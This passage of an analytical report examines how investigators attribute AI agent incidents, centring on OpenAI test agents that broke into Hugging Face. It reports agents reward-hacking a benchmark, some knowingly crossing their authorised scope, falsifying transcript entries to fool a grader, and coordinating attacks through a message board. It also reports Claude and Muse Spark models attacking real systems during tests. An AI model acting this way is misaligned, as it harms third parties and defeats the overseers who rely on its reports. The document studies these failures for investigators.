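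For example, many companies use Microsoft's dynamic groups, which add every account that satisfies a rule, such as "all member users". *Microsoft Entra agent users can join your dynamic groups* (2026) reports a test in which that rule matched an agent's user account. The agent could then inherit anything connected to the group, although nobody had decided to give it that access. If such an agent leaked a file that it could reach only through the group, investigators who called it a malicious insider would miss the most obvious fix, which is to add a condition to the rule that excludes agents.

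But inherited access can't be the whole explanation. In Palisade's shutdown experiments, different models with the same access behaved very differently. And if the researcher's account is true, the agent that reached WorkOS had inherited no access there.

The two positions are closer than their slogans suggest. Nadella also writes that handling powerful actors inside a company "isn't new", and his remedies are mostly limits on access. The practical disagreement is about what remains once permissions are set correctly. On the evidence so far, what remains is the model's own tendencies, which vary a lot between models.

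The "insider risk" label is therefore useful for deciding how much access to give a model, but poor for explaining an incident. A company applies it to every model in advance, so it can't be evidence against any particular one. Nadella may have meant the label more narrowly. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) quotes him telling an audience in Sydney in November that companies should treat "some of these models" as insider risks. Microsoft sells the controls that his argument calls for, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

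Surveys can't settle how much harm agents cause by themselves. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security company Trellix. On average, they attributed 43% of their insider incidents to careless or accidental acts by people, 29% to deliberate abuse, and 28% to AI or autonomous systems. The 28% is a poor starting probability for a rogue agent, because an incident in which an employee orders an agent to steal data could belong in either of the last two groups. In the same survey, 79% said that AI makes insider incidents slower and more complicated to investigate, so many of them may also have been unsure where an incident belonged.

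### When the score lands on the wrong party

An agent's actions can raise a user's recorded risk for months or longer. According to Microsoft, a low risk level on an Entra user account lasts six months, while medium and high levels last until someone remedies or dismisses them. Purview lets companies apply stricter scoring to people with a history of risky activity. If the sales assistant sent the records unasked under the employee's login, the employee's next large but legitimate export might raise an alert that a colleague's would not. The two alerts would look like a pattern, even though the first mistake was the main cause of the second alert.

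Purview has some protection against this. It hides users' names behind pseudonyms by default, new alerts start with the status "Needs review", and reviewers can send a reminder to someone who broke a policy by accident. But sending a reminder to an employee who did nothing still puts the agent's act on that employee's record.

The opposite mistake helps a malicious insider. Purview shows users and agents in separate sections, and an analyst who works only through the agents' alerts might disable the sales assistant and close the case. The employee would then keep their access and could give the same order to another agent. Delay also helps the employee, because Entra keeps risk detections for at most 90 days.

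An employee can also spread a theft over several agents. Suppose an alert is raised only when an agent exports more than 1,000 records. Five agents that each export 800 records for the same employee would take 4,000 without raising an alert. Totaling exports by employee would reveal the theft. If forty salespeople share one assistant, though, totaling exports by agent could let one dishonest user get the assistant blocked for the other thirty-nine.

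Companies should therefore be able to total the same activity by agent, by user and by each pair of agent and user. In the sales case, the investigator could open one case that names both the employee and the assistant, mark the cause as unknown, and restrict the route they share. If the re-runs later suggest that the partner's email was the cause, someone has to correct both records, including any score the employee's account received in the meantime.

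## How was the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion traced to a test?

The sales company can compare what its employee and its assistant did because it has both sets of records. An organisation attacked by somebody else's agent has only its own records. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, but a week passed before anyone knew that they had come from a test of hacking ability at OpenAI.

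### From an unknown attacker to OpenAI

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by "an autonomous AI agent system". The company had recorded more than 17,000 events across a swarm of short-lived computing environments, so it was very unlikely that a person had typed the commands. Hugging Face didn't know which model powered the agents, but suggested it was either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or a freely downloadable one without restrictions. It reported the incident to law enforcement. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described a shift from "AI-assisted hacking to AI-led operations".

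Both guesses about the model fit an attacker who had chosen Hugging Face as a target, and neither suggests that a company had lost control of its own test. An investigator who considers only hostile attackers can't reach that second explanation, whatever the evidence.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data, according to OpenAI's later technical report. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July. The enquiry is only weak evidence that OpenAI didn't know its own agents were responsible, because a company that knew might also have called to find out what Hugging Face had learned.

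On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected unusual activity inside the company's research network. Staff linked it to ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. This activity had played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion, and OpenAI found the connection to the intrusion only later, while investigating this separate problem. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered "this anomalous activity internally", which makes the discovery sound more direct than it was.

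The connection came on 20 July, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left in an account at an outside storage service. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. Its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. OpenAI announced its responsibility the next day.

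### What each finding ruled out

| Date | Finding | What it made unlikely | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Thousands of actions by a swarm of agents | A person working by hand | Who ran the agents, and why |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked whether the breach affected its data | A deliberate attack by OpenAI, but only slightly | Almost everything else |
| 19 July | Test agents were misbehaving inside OpenAI | An ordinary intruder in OpenAI's network | Any link to Hugging Face |
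| 20 July | The credentials matched | Two unrelated incidents | Two intruders with the same credentials |
| 20 July | The server name and storage account matched | A coincidence | An order from an employee, or a hijack by an outsider |
| August | Investigators read the transcripts and messages | An order or a hijack | Why the agents chose to attack |

The matching credentials were weak evidence by themselves, because the agents had found some of the credentials they used on the public internet, where another intruder could have found them too. OpenAI's report says only that this match made it "possible" that the two companies were investigating the same incident. The server name and storage account also matched, which made a coincidence hard to believe, because an unrelated attacker would have had to match all three details.

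None of this showed who had wanted the attack. A disloyal employee could have used the test as cover, or an outsider could have taken control of the agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the best evidence against both possibilities. It found that all or nearly all of the agents had started with ordinary ExploitGym tasks, and that the instructions limited each agent to one specified flaw in one practice target.

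The agents had also been writing to one another on an improvised message board, where an outsider could in principle have posted orders. Wijk and colleagues took 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and estimated that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the board's messages. An outsider is therefore unlikely to have directed the attack through the board.

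The owner-tracing protocol described earlier might have found the source sooner, but only if OpenAI had searched its own tests as well as its customers' sessions.

### Corrections about third parties

Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July and corrected it three days later. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists the corrections. The maintainers of ExploitGym had taken no part in OpenAI's test, and the agents hadn't used their infrastructure. The agents had worked partly from an outside system that an unknown third party had set up and that was labelled "CyberGym", the name of a similar benchmark. That system ran on the cloud service Modal, but the agents had not breached Modal's platform.

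These corrections matter because it is easy to mistake a name in a log for whoever was responsible. The label "CyberGym" could have led an investigator to blame the benchmark's makers, and the network address could have led them to blame Modal. OpenAI added on 28 July that its agents had used four accounts on four outside services. An investigator who saw only the traffic would also have suspected the holders of those accounts.

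Hugging Face also softened its account of the stolen material, which it had first described as answer keys for the benchmark. Dubach reports that the corrected account said only that the agents had reached five customer datasets that, based on their names and files, appeared related to benchmark tasks and their answers. The original wording had made the agents' motive seem more certain than the files did.

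### The warnings OpenAI already had

OpenAI's records could have made it a suspect from the start. Around 26 May, one of its teams noticed agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. They shut it down and fixed the weaknesses they knew of. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

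OpenAI's report says that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board at that time or didn't see its importance. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Eleven days after the shutdown, Hugging Face described an attack by a swarm of agents of unknown origin, and OpenAI asked about its customer data. A company that tests agents for hacking ability should probably check its own tests first when it hears of such an attack.

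### Who intended what?

OpenAI intended its models to hack the practice targets and nothing else. To measure their full ability, it had switched off the filters that normally block such work and reduced the models' tendency to refuse. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted an attack on Hugging Face, but the warnings from May to July are evidence that the company should have foreseen one.

Some of the tasks were impossible, which was a mistake. The benchmark's authors estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited through the specified flaw. At OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

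(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

This is strong evidence that impossible tasks drove agents to the board, but longer working time may also have contributed. Agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board, and an agent with an unsolvable task presumably works for longer. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving agents solvable and unsolvable tasks with the same limit on how long they may work.

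The agents were trying to get a passing score. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark, and they believed the grading software would check their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. So they began looking for ways to deceive the grader. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find information about how the grader worked.

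The agents' belief was false, because OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. They could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had. The attack was still intentional, because intention depends on the effects an actor expects, and the agents expected to learn something useful. Their error also suggests a way to test their motives, like those described earlier. Researchers could tell the agents how the grading really works and see whether they still attack. OpenAI had encrypted the main model, an internal research prototype, and withdrawn it even from its own researchers. This was a sensible way to contain the model, but it meant that Wijk and colleagues couldn't try this test or re-run the model in any other way.

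Many agents recognised that the intrusion was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server". Another acknowledged the limit but continued, writing, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents held back, including one that refused to join what it called malicious activity and another that vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none did so.

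Wijk and colleagues checked a smaller sample of 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that the agents knew their conduct was unintended. They often found such signs, but the sample was too small to show what share of the attacking agents knew.

### What the outside investigators could examine

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material they saw dated from 7 July or later. They accepted no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

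They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' full reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

These proportions describe only agents that had found the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the total. The way OpenAI selected the transcripts also affects how common attacking appears. It first supplied about 285 that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that overrepresents attackers. For the last visit it added 1,196 that matched a simple search for use of the board, whether or not the agent had attacked anyone.

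To establish motive, the investigators had AI agents read the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. An attacker could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining the attack | Attackers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Answers to a task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploration, in case something useful turned up | 44 |
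| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the practice target | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

The main reason for about 60% of them was to understand or reach the grader, and for about 30% it was to find answers or earlier attempts. The investigators warn that the two reasons are hard to separate, since an agent might want a record of an earlier attempt to see how the grader had treated it.

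Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. The software that made them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the attackers. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they worried that it had given them too charitable a picture. They noticed no deliberate deception but weren't confident they would have noticed it. Having another company's model classify the same 100 transcripts would be a fairly easy check.

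OpenAI could remove confidential information from the investigators' report. The investigators say that, apart from the removals noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

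### Records that the agents had altered

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained entries that the agents had falsified. The falsifications Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents' reasoning suggests they were meant to fool the automated grader, not people. More careful falsification would have been harder to spot, so the investigators can't rule it out.

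OpenAI's report says that none of the attempts the company observed had affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. Both statements can be true only if those logs are separate from the transcripts that the investigators received.

An investigator should treat a transcript that an agent could reach as an unprotected record, however detailed it is. Such a transcript rates C2 on Casey's scale of certainty until an independent source corroborates it. Hugging Face separately recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, and those records are an independent source for part of the attack. An action that appears in both sets of records is much better established than one that appears only in a transcript. If the agent could have hidden an action, its absence from the transcript proves little.

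The agents showed no sign of trying to alter their reasoning, even though a grader with the full transcript could have read that too. Their reasoning may therefore be better evidence of why they acted than the altered transcripts are of what they did. However, a model's written reasoning may not include everything that influenced the model.

### Was OpenAI's explanation too mild?

On 21 July, OpenAI said that its models had been "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark and had gone to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal". Critics first objected to how little OpenAI had disclosed. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who wanted far more detail "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it". Five days later, Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack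 report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* contrasted OpenAI's brief update with Hugging Face's 23-page report.

The technical report answered much of that criticism. It describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that misled other agents. It classes the behaviour as reward hacking, which means earning a task's reward without doing the task as its designers intended.

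OpenAI and the outside investigators agree that the agents were trying to pass the test and that impossible tasks contributed. But OpenAI says the agents went to Hugging Face to look for solutions, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that they went mainly to learn about the grader. The disagreement affects the remedy, because better protection for the answers would stop an agent that is trying to copy them but would do little about one that already has an answer and is trying to hide how it got it.

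"Hyperfocused" was too mild a word because it suggests that the agents overlooked a boundary, when some of them noticed it and justified crossing it. "Outlier" also fits poorly with OpenAI's account of the training. In one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task and were sometimes rewarded for results they got this way. This attack may have needed a rare combination of circumstances, but a tendency that training has strengthened could still cause harm in other circumstances. The outside investigators couldn't test this part of the explanation because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the training.

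After the incident, OpenAI built a test that re-runs ExploitGym and measures how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In early experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the standing instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI gives its customers. This suggests that the stripped-down set-up was an important cause of the incident. The customer set-up wouldn't necessarily have prevented it, though, since a hundredfold reduction from 700 attackers would still leave seven.

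### Accident, rogue agent or misconfiguration?

OpenAI didn't intend the attack, so "accident" is a fair description of the company's part but a poor one of what the agents did. They chose to enter Hugging Face's systems because of what they expected to find there, not because they had misread an instruction or a tool had failed.

"Misconfiguration" covers more of the case. The benchmark contained impossible tasks, and agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another could communicate through a shared service. The agents also exploited software flaws that the supplier didn't know about, which are weaknesses rather than wrong settings. These faults explain why the attack could succeed and why so many agents were looking for a way round their tasks. They don't fully explain why an agent would attack another company instead of reporting that its task was impossible, since the agent that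 refused to join had access to the same board.

Dubach objects to the word "rogue" because thousands of actions don't prove a hostile goal or a human-like motive, and because people chose the agents' goal, tools and permissions. Both points are right, but an agent can be rogue in the strict sense without being generally hostile. The label is supported by the fact that no person told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but weakened because the impossible tasks and the missing standing instructions explain some of their behaviour.

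"Rogue agent" is therefore the closest single label for the agents that knew the attack was out of bounds, but it leaves out OpenAI's contribution. It fits some of the other agents less well. In the study of motives, a quarter of the 100 attackers had joined at least partly because another agent had assigned them work. They resemble hijacked agents because text from elsewhere steered them, although it came from other agents in the same test rather than an outsider. OpenAI had also trained its models to collaborate with other agents in some settings, so they may have believed these assignments were legitimate.

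### What do Anthropic's and Meta's cases change?

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The runs involved test environments from Irregular, a company that evaluates models for AI developers. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

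Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, and it continued the attack.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the system's calendar showed the year 2026.
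- An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a fault in what the model tries to do). This is reasonable for most of the behaviour, since the company itself had given the models a false belief, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well. Anthropic says that models which recognised a real system and kept going did so because they thought it was part of the challenge. Its detailed account reports that reasoning in only two of the four runs, so the other two still need an explanation.

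Meta disclosed a similar case in early August. US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote in a letter to Meta that the company's Muse Spark 1.1 model had conducted an "autonomous attack" on a real target during a test. Fortune (2026) reports that Irregular had inadvertently given the model internet access. According to The News, Irregular called the incident the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. As with Amazon's Kiro, the two descriptions are compatible, because the internet access made the attack possible and the model carried it out.

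These cases should change an investigator's prior odds less than three disclosures in about two weeks might suggest. Anthropic's and Meta's incidents share a cause at one supplier, so they aren't independent evidence of how often test environments fail. The disclosures also came close together partly because companies had started looking. Anthropic found all its cases within a day of beginning its review, though the earliest dated from April. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, wrote after the first two disclosures that they "do not establish an industry pattern" but show that the risk is no longer hypothetical. There may well be more undiscovered cases, since the two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the break-ins.

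By Anthropic's figures, about one hacking-test run in 23,500 led to a break-in. But an investigator who starts with a break-in needs to know what share of such attacks come from tests, and nobody has that figure. The rate is also almost no help in assessing the sales assistant, which had its normal safeguards and no instruction to attack anything.

The cases matter most to the victim of an unknown agent, who now has to consider that it escaped from a test. Suppose the victim initially gives an escaped test a probability of 2% and a criminal attack 98%, then finds that the intruder mainly sought benchmark material. If that finding is 50 times as likely with an escaped test as with a criminal attack, the probability of an escaped test rises to about 51%.

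The disclosures also made "my test escaped" a plausible excuse. By the time of the WorkOS intrusion in October, anyone who had deliberately used an agent to attack a company would have known this, so the claim deserves little weight by itself. An investigator should ask for the original task, the transcripts and a record from before the attack showing that the test existed.
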